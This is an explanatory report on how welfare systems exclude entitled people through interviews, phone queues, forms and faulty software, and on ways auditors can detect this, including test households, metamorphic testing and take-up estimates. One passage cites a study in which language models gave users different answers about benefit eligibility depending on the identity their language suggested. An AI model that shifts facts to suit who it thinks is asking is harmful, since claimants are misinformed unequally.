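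*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 65,000 applicants in one county. Some could start the interview themselves, at a time that suited them. Their approval rate was 6 percentage points higher than the other applicants', and twice as many were approved early. If the county approved the additional applicants correctly, at least six in every 100 applicants were entitled but would have been refused under the ordinary procedure. The true share could be higher, because some entitled people presumably missed the flexible interview too.

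Daw and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues in Boulder County, Colorado, in which people who got text messages about flexible interviews were 10% more likely to complete one than people who got the reminder by post. They also cite a study by Homonoff and Somerville of people renewing their food aid. People with later interviews had less time to reschedule and were less likely to keep their aid, including people who were still eligible.

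People who miss an interview may still badly need the money. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, by Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, linked food aid files to credit reports and used experiments with flexible interviews to compare similar households. It found that refusals for procedural reasons led to more debt, more missed payments and lower credit scores.

All these studies change a step, such as a trip to an office or a telephone call, and count who gets through. None changes a question or a list of answers, so they cannot show how much of the exclusion comes from the fixed categories. Someone may give up because the form is long, because no answer fits, or because they cannot get time off work to call. An agency could separate these causes by adding one missing question, or a "don't know" option, for a random half of applicants. It would also have to check the decisions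 to measure the harm to people who finish every step but end up in the wrong category.

### Missouri: interviews that people could not get

In Missouri, applicants missed interviews because the state did not answer the phone. Its software denied any application without an interview within 30 days, even if the applicant had tried to get one. *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes the system.

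When the queue was full, the telephone software estimated the wait and added two hours. If the result fell after closing time, the software played a message and ended the call. The lines were open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 the centre routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July 2023 it turned away 64,053 interview calls. The state offered appointments only to callers who got into a queue, so the callers it turned away, who most needed an appointment, never heard about them.

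The state also telephoned applicants, but most got only one call. A person who answered at work could press 2 to say they had no time to talk just then, but the software then permanently removed their application from the call list. The system had no way to record that someone wanted a call back later.

Mary Holmes, who gave the case its name, called at least 11 times in a month and repeatedly waited more than two hours. The state refused her application in February 2022 for failure to interview. Denise Davis applied three times. The state never registered her first application, so there was no decision to count. It says the social security number was wrong. It refused her second because she had not had an interview, although she had called several times a week. Both women got food aid after they sued and the state interviewed them.

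The two women's case files correctly recorded that they were refused because neither had had an interview. The telephone system held the evidence that they had tried to get one. It asked callers for a case number or social security number, so the state could presumably have matched the calls to the refusals. In early 2023 the state changed the message callers heard and relabelled the calls it turned away from "deflected" to "redirected", but these callers still reached nobody.

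In 2023 Missouri refused almost 60,000 applications and renewals for lack of an interview. The ruling is less clear about what share of cases this was. One passage gives half of all applications in one month, and another gives more than half of all refusals in July. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri reported that 48% of applications had failed for this reason alone in March 2025, and ordered the state to reduce that share to 20%. NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement by the applicants' lawyers, gives 37% for September, but as a share of refusals rather than applications. If, hypothetically, the state had refused half of all applications that month, 37% of refusals would be 18.5% of applications, which would meet the target.

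The number of calls does not show how many people were affected. Daw and colleagues point out that callers who hang up usually try again, because they have nowhere else to go for food aid. Long queues therefore lead to more calls, and the standard formula for staffing a call centre underestimates the staff needed because it assumes that people who hang up do not call back.

The 2025 order also prohibited the state from refusing anyone for lack of an interview if the centre had turned away more than one of their calls or had twice kept them on hold for over 15 minutes. To comply, the state would have had to use its call records when deciding cases. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, cancelled the order in *Holmes v. Bax*. The judges agreed that Missouri had violated the constitutional rights of Holmes and Davis, and that a hearing after the refusal was not enough protection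 when people needed the money for food. But they held that applicants cannot sue under the food aid law itself. They also found that the lower court had ordered changes for the whole state without considering whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

Any new court order must be limited to what the plaintiffs need. That may protect Holmes and Davis, but the thousands who hung up and went away are not parties to the case. In November 2026, *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (Cunningham, 2026) reported that applications were rising while approvals were falling. Advocates suspect that added paperwork is keeping eligible people out. The trend alone cannot show this, since more ineligible people may also be applying.

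### Renewal without a form

The largest recent count of procedural denials comes from Medicaid. During the pandemic, states had to keep people enrolled without the usual renewals, and in 2023 they began checking everyone's eligibility again. By the end of this process, they had renewed coverage for more than 56 million people and ended it for more than 25 million, according to KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*. About 17 million of those who lost coverage, or 69%, lost it for paperwork or procedural reasons.

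Nobody knows how many of the 17 million still qualified. Some had probably found insurance through a job and ignored the letter, and others never received it. Nebraska's first results under the work requirement are ambiguous for the same reason.

States renewed many people without asking them for anything, by checking data they already had. Becker's Dental's *Medicaid disenrollment surpasses 25M*, which repeats KFF's figures, reports that these were 61% of the 54.9 million successful renewals at that point. About 33 million people therefore had no deadline to miss or letter to lose. No reminder or helpline in the trials above came close to removing burden on that scale, and a form seems unlikely to add anything for people the data describe well.

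Suppose the agency in the invented example can enrol 8,000 of the 10,000 entitled people from its own data, and the other 2,000 still have to apply. Even if 40% of those applicants fail, twice the old rate, 800 people go without help instead of 2,000. But all 800 are now people whom the data describe badly, and the agency has even less reason to suspect a problem because most people are enrolled without difficulty.

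In the Dutch child benefit scheme, the people left over included families with ties abroad. Missouri had a waiver of the renewal interview for households without earnings whose adults are all elderly or disabled. Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy and had told the state that he was disabled, apparently qualified, but in 2023 the state still required him to have an interview. He called about ten times for help with his renewal papers and never reached anyone, though his benefits did not lapse. The state said that the waiver was "built into" its processes. The appeals judges noted that it was unclear whether anybody had ever put it in writing, so applicants whom the software overlooked may have had no written rule to cite.

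Automatic enrolment also brings in people whom a form would have deterred, and some of them may not need the help. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which Alatas and colleagues required households to apply in person for a welfare programme that normally enrolled them automatically. This deterred better-off households more than poor ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted.

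When an agency renews cover, it has a list of the people it could not match in its data and can telephone them before ending their cover. It may have no such list for new claims, because a family that appears in no database is not counted among the unmatched.

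## Testing a system with constructed applicants

Auditors who cannot find the missing families in an agency's files can submit applications for similar, invented families and see what results the system returns. They need neither a claimant willing to come forward nor access to the software's code. But they can enter only facts that the system has a field for, so they should first find out which facts those are.

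### Reviewing the schema against the law

A schema review compares the law with the application form. The auditor lists every legal condition that can change an award, then goes through the form with many different answers to reveal hidden follow-up questions, and looks for the field that records each condition. Some conditions have no field. Others share a field with something the law treats differently, or are recorded only through a default value. CPAG found the missing exemptions in Universal Credit in much this way.

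Pennsylvania's benefits website, another example, has a short screening questionnaire that gives people an informal indication of which benefits they could get. Escher and Banovic (2020) audited this tool in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, and the table lists some of the rules they describe next to the tool's fields. The default in the table comes from Universal Credit.

| Legal condition | Field | Result of the review |
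|---|---|---|
| Foster children get free school meals whatever the family earns | None | No field |
| For food aid, a household is people who live together and buy and prepare meals together | List of household members | Merged field |
| Universal Credit can start up to a month before the claim for some people | Date of submission | Default only |
| For food aid, the wages of a pupil aged 17 or under who lives with a parent do not count | Age, school level, income | Covered |

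Homeless, migrant and runaway children have an automatic right to free school meals, and the tool had no question about them either. The merged field could harm a lodger who earns $12,000 a year, buys her own food and cooks for herself. If she lists the couple she lives with, who together earn $70,000, the tool treats all three as one household with an income of $82,000.

Tracing a system's fields back to the law can reveal questions that have no legal purpose. When a user asked about cash assistance, Pennsylvania's tool showed a question about whether each female household member aged 10 to 60 had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no rule on cash assistance that required this information. A woman who finds the question humiliating may close the page.

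Compiling the list of conditions takes the most work. Pennsylvania's rules for the five benefits ran to hundreds of pages, and nobody had compiled the ones that affect eligibility. The cash assistance manual still described a programme that the state had abolished on 1 August 2019. A reviewer who overlooks a condition will also overlook its missing field. A review also cannot show whether software uses its fields correctly. The tool handled the teenager's wages incorrectly, but a review would not catch this because all the necessary fields exist.

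### Pennsylvania's screening tool

The "Do I Qualify?" tool sat next to the "Apply Now" button and used the same colours and icons as the full application, so people could easily take its answer as official. Someone wrongly told "no" had no file and no decision to appeal. The state refused a request for the source code.

Escher and Banovic took their test households from the 2017 Pennsylvania responses to the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The survey lacked four facts that the tool asked for, such as a household's total savings and other resources, so they estimated these from other surveys. They wrote a script that opened the website, filled in the fields for each household and saved the results. It ran at most ten sessions at once and paused when the site slowed down, to avoid disturbing real users.

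A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the statutes and manuals into a program that determined which of the same households were eligible. Where the tool did not collect enough information to determine eligibility, the researchers wrote a strict and a generous version of the rule. They then compared the program's answers with the tool's for all 68,983 households.

| Benefit | Eligible according to the tool | Eligible according to the coded law |
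|---|---|---|
| Child care aid | 0 | 3,198 (strict) or 4,641 (generous) |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food aid | 21,071 | 21,568 (strict) or 26,945 (generous) |

The tool refused child care aid to every household. To rule out a fault in their script, the researchers typed in ten of the eligible families by hand, and the tool refused them too. A real parent would have seen only one refusal, which might well have been correct, so the pattern became visible only when somebody entered thousands of families.

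For school meals, the tool approved 939 households that were ineligible under the coded law, including a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815. It also appears from the totals to have refused 19 entitled households, 16 of which had a foster child. An auditor who looked only at the number of approvals would have thought the tool generous and missed these refusals.

The food aid errors led the researchers to the rule on teenagers' wages. One test family had two parents earning $39,000 between them, a younger son, and a 16-year-old son earning $5,000. The income limit for four people was $41,200, and the law doesn't count the teenager's wages, so the family qualified. The tool included his wages, calculated an income of $44,000 and rejected the family. When a researcher changed the boy's wages to zero, the tool approved the family.

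The tool also refused cash assistance to grandparents raising grandchildren, although they can get it for the children even if their own income is too high. For health insurance, it approved all but 380 of the 68,983 households, so it wrongly discouraged few people but also gave households little information.

Some burdens did not show up in the answers. When a woman entered a man as her husband, the tool filled in the matching relationship on his page, but same-sex couples had to enter the relationship twice. This small compliance burden need not change anyone's entitlement, and the researchers noticed it only because they used the screens themselves.

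The audit does not show how many people gave up because of a wrong answer. Escher and Banovic point out that the errors may matter little if people apply anyway, but that people who are deterred from applying might be better off never seeing the tool.

It is unclear what the state has fixed. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *COMPASS Quick Reference Guide* (2024) describes a questionnaire now called "See if you Qualify", which has new steps and lists benefits a household "might not qualify for" in its results. ELRC Region 5's *New Look and Website Coming for COMPASS* announced a redesign of the whole site. Neither mentions the errors found in the audit. The quickest way to find out would be to enter the test households again. Escher and Banovic recommend doing this periodically because the rules and income limits change.

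### Changing one fact at a time

Coding the law for five benefits takes a lot of work. *Metamorphic testing* takes less. Software engineers use it when nobody knows the right answer in advance, which they call the *oracle problem*. The tester enters two cases that differ in one fact and checks only how the two answers relate. For example, nobody knows how many results a search engine should return for "housing", but a search for "housing Leeds" should not return more.

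*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas to express how the results for two similar cases should be related. For a benefit, let *F(x)* be the amount that household *x* receives. If *x* and *y* are identical except that a schoolchild in *x* has a job, and the law ignores such wages, then the formula is *F(x) = F(y)*. If they are identical except that *x* pays more rent, and the law helps with rent, then it is *F(x) ≥ F(y)*.

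Suppose a benefit pays a family $600 a month minus 30% of its income. The law ignores schoolchildren's wages and adds $50 if a parent is disabled, but the programmer forgot both rules. The tester knows whether each fact should raise, lower or not change the award, but she has not worked out the amounts. She starts with two parents who earn $1,000, and the program awards them $300.

| One change | Relation | New award | Test |
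|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the children in a different order | Same award | $300 | Passes |
| Parents earn $100 more | No higher | $270 | Passes |
| Son aged 16 earns $400 | Same award | $180 | Fails |
| One parent is disabled | No lower | $300 | Passes |

The third test exposes one of the mistakes. The last test passes even though the family should now get $350, because it requires only that the award be no lower. If the tester had required a higher award, she would have caught the second mistake too.

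Tests that change a household's details and require only the same answer, or one at least as good, can miss a total failure. Pennsylvania's tool refused child care aid to everybody, so it would have passed every such test. An auditor should therefore include some changes that must turn a "no" into a "yes", such as lowering a family's income from far above the limit to far below it.

Escher and Banovic also used this method, though not under that name. To test whether the question about operations had any effect, they took 9,074 households in which a woman had had a hysterectomy, changed that answer to "no" and entered the households again. No result changed. In the case of the teenager's wages, changing one number showed which rule the software had broken.

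Most of the evidence from larger tests comes from tax. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations for American income tax, and used them to test four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Their software generated tens of thousands of random taxpayers in pairs, then fitted a decision tree (a series of yes/no splits) to the passes and failures to describe when the program went wrong.

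The 2020 version gave a tax credit for low-paid workers to married couples who earned too much for it, and to married people who filed separately and were ineligible that year. These errors favour taxpayers at first, but American courts hold taxpayers responsible for them. Taxpayers may therefore face a penalty later, much as Robodebt's victims received bills years after their benefits.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi (2024), in *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software*, extend the argument to benefits. They treat the Pennsylvania audit as a related kind of test, in which two programs that implement the same law should give the same answer. They report no new tests of a benefit system, so the method remains largely unproven there. They also report that the tax program's error over separate filers disappeared in the 2021 version without any change to the code, because the law now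 allowed those filers the credit. Testers therefore have to update their relations whenever the law changes.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) builds on the idea by comparing several related taxpayers at once, to catch systematic errors that pairs can miss. For a benefit, a tester could enter families with incomes of $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200 and check that each step lowers the award by the same amount. This would reveal a sudden drop that the law does not provide for, which a test of each pair would miss if it required only that the family with the higher income receive no higher award.

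The method can also test chatbots, whose answers may depend on how a question is phrased. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 eligibility questions to measure whether language models became more or less likely to tell users they were eligible for a government benefit depending on the identity the users' language suggested. Before claimants use a chatbot, agencies could run a similar test in which the only change to each question is the addition of spelling mistakes, dialect or a second-language speaker's grammar.

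### Checks against rules written as code

If an agency has written the law as a program, software can generate the test cases. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that does this for programs written in Catala, a language designed for laws that consist of a general rule and many exceptions. The tool runs the program on one invented person and records each condition that decided the result. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints) to find a person who would meet the new conditions. It repeats this until it has tried every path through the program or run out of time.

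Goutagny and colleagues illustrate their testing tool with a 20% tax whose rate falls to 10% for households that earn $10,000 or less and to 15% for those with three or more children. The rules do not say which rate applies to a household that meets both conditions. The tool generates such a household and reports the conflict, so that a lawyer can decide what the law means before a real family receives an arbitrary answer. For French housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time.

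Public administrations often write test cases by hand, which is slow and can miss unusual combinations. But CUTECat generates test cases only for paths that exist in the code. If nobody has coded the exemption for foster children, CUTECat has no condition to reverse, so it generates no test family with a foster child. If a programmer has misread the law, the test cases will also follow the misreading, unless a lawyer checks the results.

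Formal checks can also start from the notice a claimant receives. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) examined notices from CalFresh, California's food aid programme. They used a language model to translate the state's rules and the reasons given in each notice into logical statements. They then used a solver to check for contradictions between the rules, the reasons and the outcome.

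In one case, a county in California ended a man's food aid because his monthly income of $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit) exceeded the limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

They repeated this for 50 cases from published appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer about 98% of the time. It was less reliable at naming the right rule, especially in cases about income. The reversed cases are also easier to catch than real mistakes, because few agencies would write that an applicant's income is too high and then approve the application.

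Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that the framework checks whether a stated reason could justify a decision, not whether the decision was right. It would pass a refusal that counted a back payment as regular income, unless the case file also contained the correct income. It could still give claimants grounds for an appeal by exposing letters whose reasons have no basis in the rules.

### What constructed applicants miss

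Test households are built from data that has its own categories. Escher and Banovic could not estimate who had grown up in foster care because the survey they tried included too few people who had, so they assigned this status at random to 0.45% of people aged 18 to 24. This can show whether the software responds to the foster care field, but not what happens to young people whose time in care has also left them without a job, an address or documents. A household survey is also likely to miss many people who sleep rough or move between friends' homes.

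When a tool requires a monthly income and the survey records only a yearly one, the method divides the yearly figure by twelve. Robodebt also averaged yearly income. Test households built this way have steady incomes, so they cannot reveal an error that affects only people whose pay varies. Such a test would miss cases like Danielle Johnson's, in which two paydays fell in one Universal Credit period.

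An audit can also repeat the omissions of the system it examines. Pennsylvania's tool had no question about who cooked together, so the coded version of the law treated everyone in a home as doing so. Both programs therefore gave the same wrong result for the lodger. The schema review finds this error, which the comparison of 68,983 households misses, and that is a good reason to do the review first.

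Random selection is weak at finding small groups. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues use a statistical rule for how many tests in a row must pass before the tester has very strong evidence that at least a share *θ* of similar cases would pass:

*K* ≥ log 100 ÷ −log *θ*

For *θ* = 95%, this gives 90 tests. But only 16 of Pennsylvania's 68,983 test households had a foster child and depended on the missing question, so a random sample of 90 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. A system can therefore pass the test and still fail every member of a group that Parliament or Congress chose to protect.

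The auditor's reading of the law may be wrong as well. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. The extract covered three kinds of debt, and a correct tool had to consider each separately. Only two teams managed this, one of the nine made up of computer scientists and one of the six that paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Some tools asked about child support but never about student loans. The participants did not notice their errors.

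These were short exercises by students, so professional teams may do better. Still, a disagreement between a benefit system and an auditor's program shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Escher and Banovic reduced the risk of errors in their own program by using strict and generous versions of the rules and checking surprising results by hand. If auditors published their coded rules, the agency's lawyers could dispute them.

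Testing with constructed applicants works best for clear-cut rules, such as income limits. No program can settle questions that the law leaves to an official's judgement, such as whether a woman whose boyfriend stays four nights a week is part of a couple. Tests may still help with such questions if experts agree on which way a change to an applicant's record should move the result. For example, adding dementia to an older person's record in Australia's aged care tool should never lower the level they are assigned, and should raise it for at least some people who can wash and dress themselves.

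Finally, outside auditors can seldom test the decisions that matter most, because filing an invented application for a benefit is fraud. For this reason, Escher and Banovic tested a screening tool instead. An agency could solve this problem by giving auditors access to a copy of its real system that accepts invented applicants and makes no payments.

### Cases from advisers' files

Auditors can test only the circumstances they think of, and legal advisers regularly see ones the designers did not anticipate. A few well-chosen cases can be enough to reveal an exclusion. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe a study of tax software for 2005 by Nina Olson, who was then the National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers within the US tax authority. She used four fictitious scenarios, some of which involved people who qualified for special relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several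 programs never asked about the hurricane, so these taxpayers would have lost the relief.

A legal-aid organisation could build a collection of such cases from its closed files. It would remove names, change identifying details, and record the circumstances as the client first described them, before an adviser translated them into the form's terms. For each case, a lawyer would add the correct outcome and the fact that decided it. The cases of the British tenant who had lived in supported homeless accommodation and the Michigan woman who needed Medicaid's category for disabled workers would each make a test.

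A tester would then try to enter each constructed applicant into the system. If no field can take the decisive fact, the system has failed the test, and the tester should record this instead of choosing the nearest answer. If the fact fits, the tester compares the result with the correct outcome, then changes that one fact and checks that the result changes as the law requires. The agency could rerun all the cases before each new version of the software or the rules takes effect. Published appeal decisions, like those Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used, could supply more cases without the need to open anyone's private file.

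Libraries and food banks could add the stories of people who gave up on the form and never found an adviser.

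## Finding exclusion in records, surveys and complaints

A test household can show that a benefit system mishandles subtenants, people who rent from another tenant, but not how many subtenants have lost money. An auditor needs data about real people to estimate that number. The agency's computer records contain some of this data, and the rest has to come from surveys, charities and the people who went without benefits.

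### Traces in the agency's own data

Online forms usually keep a log, a time-stamped record of each screen a person opens. For each question, the auditor counts the people who saw it and the people who never got past it. If 8,000 people reach a question about bank details and 480 never get past it, the question's drop-off rate is 6%. People who come back the next day with their bank card do not count as drop-outs.

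People may abandon a form because of what a question asks, or because they are tired by the time they reach it. *SurveyMan* (2014), which describes a programming tool for questionnaires, separates the two causes by randomising the order of the questions. If people quit at the same question wherever it appears, it may be unclear, offensive or burdensome. If they quit at the same point whatever the question, the questionnaire is probably too long. An agency cannot freely reorder a benefit form, because many questions depend on earlier answers, but it could ask a random half of applicants for bank details on the fifth screen instead of the twelfth. Counts of where people quit miss anyone who entered something untrue to get past a question, and anyone who never opened the form.

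An auditor should also count how often each stored answer occurs, and how often the software filled it in instead of the claimant. If the agency refuses far more households with a default "no" than households that answered "no" themselves, the default may be wrong for many of the households that received it. Nobody can make this comparison if the system stores only the answer and not its source.

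To check the "other" category, the auditor can draw 100 of its records at random, read the notes and telephone people whose notes are blank. If 40 of the 100 cases involve the same circumstance, the form lacks a category for it. A low number of "other" answers is harder to interpret, because the named categories may fit nearly everybody or claimants may be picking the nearest wrong answer to avoid a delay.

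Reversals on appeal can also point to a bad category, as in this invented example:

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income too high | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| No valid tenancy | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.8% |

Eight of the ten people who challenged the tenancy decision won, and the agency has not looked again at the other 990. A manager who looks only at the last column will miss this and worry about income instead. As with the aged care reviews, the error rate is probably lower among people who did not appeal than among those who did, but some people do not appeal because they fear losing more. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that some Australian families are reluctant to ask for a review of an older person's level of care in case the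 new level is lower.

Officials who know that a category is wrong often find a way around it. One case manager, for example, offered to make a monthly correction by hand for a disabled British tenant. In Australia, where assessors cannot override an aged care level, the health department is adding a function for editing the answers after an assessment. An expert in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* objects that the function creates inefficiencies and avoids deeper questions about the tool. But if the system keeps both versions of the answers, an auditor can count the edits that lift somebody just over a cut-off. A cluster of these edits would suggest that assessors are changing answers to correct levels. The count would miss assessors who pick the more generous answer the first time.

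Monthly enrolment by category can reveal a fault that begins suddenly. The 10% fall in Michigan's disability category could have several causes, and to tell them apart an auditor also needs to know how many people joined, how many left the programme and how many the software moved to another category. Suppose a category shrinks from 50,000 people to 45,000 in a year, and 4,000 of the missing 5,000 are found in a limited plan, most of them having moved in the month after a software update. The auditor should then check the update first. This method would miss a fault that has affected a category since the software's first day, because enrolment would not suddenly fall.

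### Comparing claimants with a survey

An auditor can also compare the agency's files with a household survey. Suppose the survey finds that 3% of the households eligible for a rent allowance are subtenants. If subtenants claimed as often as other eligible households, about 1,200 of the agency's 40,000 claims would have the code "subtenant", but only 400 do.

The survey is a sample, so the 3% is uncertain. If it included 2,000 eligible households, 60 of them were subtenants, and the expected number could plausibly be from about 900 to 1,500. A count of 400 is still far too low, unless the survey defined subtenants more broadly than the law does.

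The comparison does not explain the gap. Some subtenants may have claimed under "tenant" or "other", perhaps without losing any money. Others may not have claimed because the form asked for a lease in their own name, or because they did not want the main tenant to find out. The method also works only for groups that the survey identifies, and a survey that starts from a list of addresses will miss most people who move between friends' sofas.

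### Estimating take-up

To estimate take-up, analysts usually combine a survey with a *microsimulation* model, a program that applies the benefit rules to each household in the survey. They count the households that the model finds entitled but that do not receive the benefit, and scale the number up to the whole population. Take-up is then:

recipients ÷ (recipients + entitled non-recipients)

If the survey points to 10,000 entitled non-recipients of the rent allowance, take-up is 40,000 ÷ 50,000, or 80%.

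The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the survey. Suppose the area also has 500,000 households that are not entitled, and 1% of them understate their income by enough to look entitled. The estimated number of entitled non-recipients then rises from 10,000 to 15,000, and estimated take-up falls to 73%. The model also cannot apply a condition that the survey does not ask about, such as having spent three months in a hostel.

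The British government publishes estimates of how many eligible pensioners receive Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. In 2023–24, 62% of those entitled to it received it, and up to 950,000 eligible families did not (Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025)). A newer edition covers 2024–25, according to a minister's November 2026 answer to an MP (UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026)).

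Universal Credit had no such figure in October 2025. DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2025) explains that the department could not finish a measure while many people were still on the older benefits that Universal Credit replaces. That obstacle has almost gone, as DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026) reports only 1,131 people still in the process of moving at the end of March 2026.

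DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that existing claimants could have received £3.7 billion more in 2025–26, or 1.2% of benefit spending, if they had told the department accurately about their circumstances. DWP says it cannot calculate the correct amount without accurate information. But the tenant who had lived in homeless accommodation lost money because the Universal Credit form had no question covering her situation, not because she reported it inaccurately, so the estimate may not include her loss.

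The take-up rate for one benefit can also leave out people who are missing from another. The Scottish Government estimates the number of children eligible for the Scottish Child Payment in each council area from families already on Universal Credit or tax credits, so a family that gave up on the Universal Credit form is counted neither as eligible nor as receiving the payment. Take-up of the payment could be 100% while that family receives neither benefit. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) does not yet estimate take-up for disability and carer benefits, because people were still moving to them from the UK-wide system.

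### A benefit with a known list of recipients

When an agency replaces a benefit and asks its recipients to claim the new one, it can use its existing records to count those who don't. DWP could do this when Universal Credit replaced tax credits, which were payments to low earners and families with children. By April 2025 it had written to 651,000 households that received tax credits but no other old benefit, giving them three months to claim Universal Credit. DWP's *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026) reports that 195,000 of them, or 30%, did not claim.

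| Household's earnings | Households invited | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| From employment only | 421,690 | 75% |
| From self-employment only | 84,170 | 56% |
| From both | 45,590 | 53% |
| None recorded | 99,110 | 69% |

If the households with self-employed earnings had claimed as often as those with only an employer's wage, about 26,000 more would have claimed. Self-employed households were still less likely to claim after the analysts allowed for other differences, including the size of the tax credit award. An auditor can use this gap to decide where to look first, but it does not prove wrongful exclusion, because some of these households may no longer have qualified after a change in their work or earnings.

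### Counting people with two lists

Where no such list exists, two incomplete ones can help. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, put them back, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. With *n1* people on one list, *n2* on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n1* × *n2* ÷ *m*

The agency has 400 claims with the code "subtenant". Suppose a tenants' charity knows 150 eligible subtenants, and 40 of them are among the 400. If being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the share of the charity's subtenants with the agency's code (40 of 150) should match the share of all eligible subtenants with it (400 of *N*). So *N* = 400 × 150 ÷ 40 = 1,500. This matches the survey estimate, which was 3% of the 50,000 entitled households.

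The auditor can then look up the charity's other 110 clients. Suppose 50 have claimed under a different code and 60 are not in the files. If the same proportions hold for all 1,500 subtenants, about 500 have the wrong code and 600 have not claimed. The first group needs a better question on the form, and the second needs outreach or a form that does not put them off.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but they rarely are. Suppose the charity helped 20 of the 40 to choose the right code. Without that help, 380 claimants would have had it, including 20 of the charity's clients, and the formula would give 380 × 150 ÷ 20 = 2,850 people, so the estimate of 1,500 is much too low. A misspelt name raises the estimate if it makes the auditor miss a match. A third list can expose some of the links between lists, but the formula does not count people whom no agency or charity has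 ever met, because they cannot appear on any list.

### Asking the people who went without

In a *blind review*, experienced officials decide a random sample of past cases again without seeing the first result. The sample should include some approvals, or the reviewers will know that every case ended in a refusal. The reviewers also have to talk to the claimant, because the stored fields leave out anything the form did not ask about.

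Suppose an auditor samples 300 refusals, and reviewers reach 240 of the people and find that 24 of them were entitled. The error rate among those reached is 10%. The rate for the whole sample could be as low as 8% (24 in 300) if none of the other 60 were entitled, or as high as 28% (84 in 300) if all of them were. People with no fixed address or working phone are probably common among the 60, so 8% may be too low. A plain random sample will also contain few people from rare categories, so the auditor should sample those categories separately.

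People who never claimed have no decision to review, but interviewers can ask them why they didn't claim. DWP commissioned a survey of former tax credit recipients who had not claimed Universal Credit. Of these, 30% thought that claiming was too much effort, 28% did not know whether they would be eligible, 26% thought they earned too much, and 19% had expected the department to move them automatically. Respondents could give more than one reason.

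Follow-up interviews helped explain the low rate among self-employed people. They expected trouble documenting earnings that varied from month to month, and some had savings set aside for business costs or periods without work. Savings above Universal Credit's usual limit of £16,000 would not have ruled them out at first, because DWP ignores the excess for 12 months when it moves people from tax credits. Interviews can be used to distinguish such worries from a considered decision to do without, which claim rates cannot, but they don't show how common the worries are. DWP published the reasons people gave, but to estimate exclusion it would also have to check which of them were entitled.

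Most researchers have no list of non-claimants to draw on. *Precarious Experiences* (2024), for example, uses interviews and survey responses from people who had claimed Universal Credit online. Such a study can describe the burden of claiming, but it will miss many people who found it too great. People an auditor meets through libraries and food banks are not a random sample either.

### Complaints and the unexamined tool

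A single complaint can sometimes expose a fault that no statistic would. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes one such case, involving a man whom it calls Mr D, who had asked Australia for protection. One division of a tribunal sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs for a new decision. A second division later found that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with his case.

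Staff recorded the second finding without the reason. The computer system then treated Mr D as someone who had not properly applied for a review, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the temporary visa that let him stay and work. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months. Two applications for a new visa failed before a third succeeded, though the department had held the tribunal's full decision all along. The department agreed to review how it records tribunal decisions and whether its automated decisions have enough safeguards.

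One complaint doesn't show how many other people had the same entry. The department could find out by searching its records for every "no jurisdiction" finding followed by an automatic cancellation. An auditor can do the same with any legal adviser's file, by identifying the codes that the client's case left in the records and counting the cases with the same pattern.

When the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about Australia's aged care tool in April 2026, critics said he was examining everything except the tool. HelloCare compares this to auditing wrong answers without checking the formula behind them. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reports that officials had also not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. The critics were partly right, since the Ombudsman's October report did not test whether the levels were correct.

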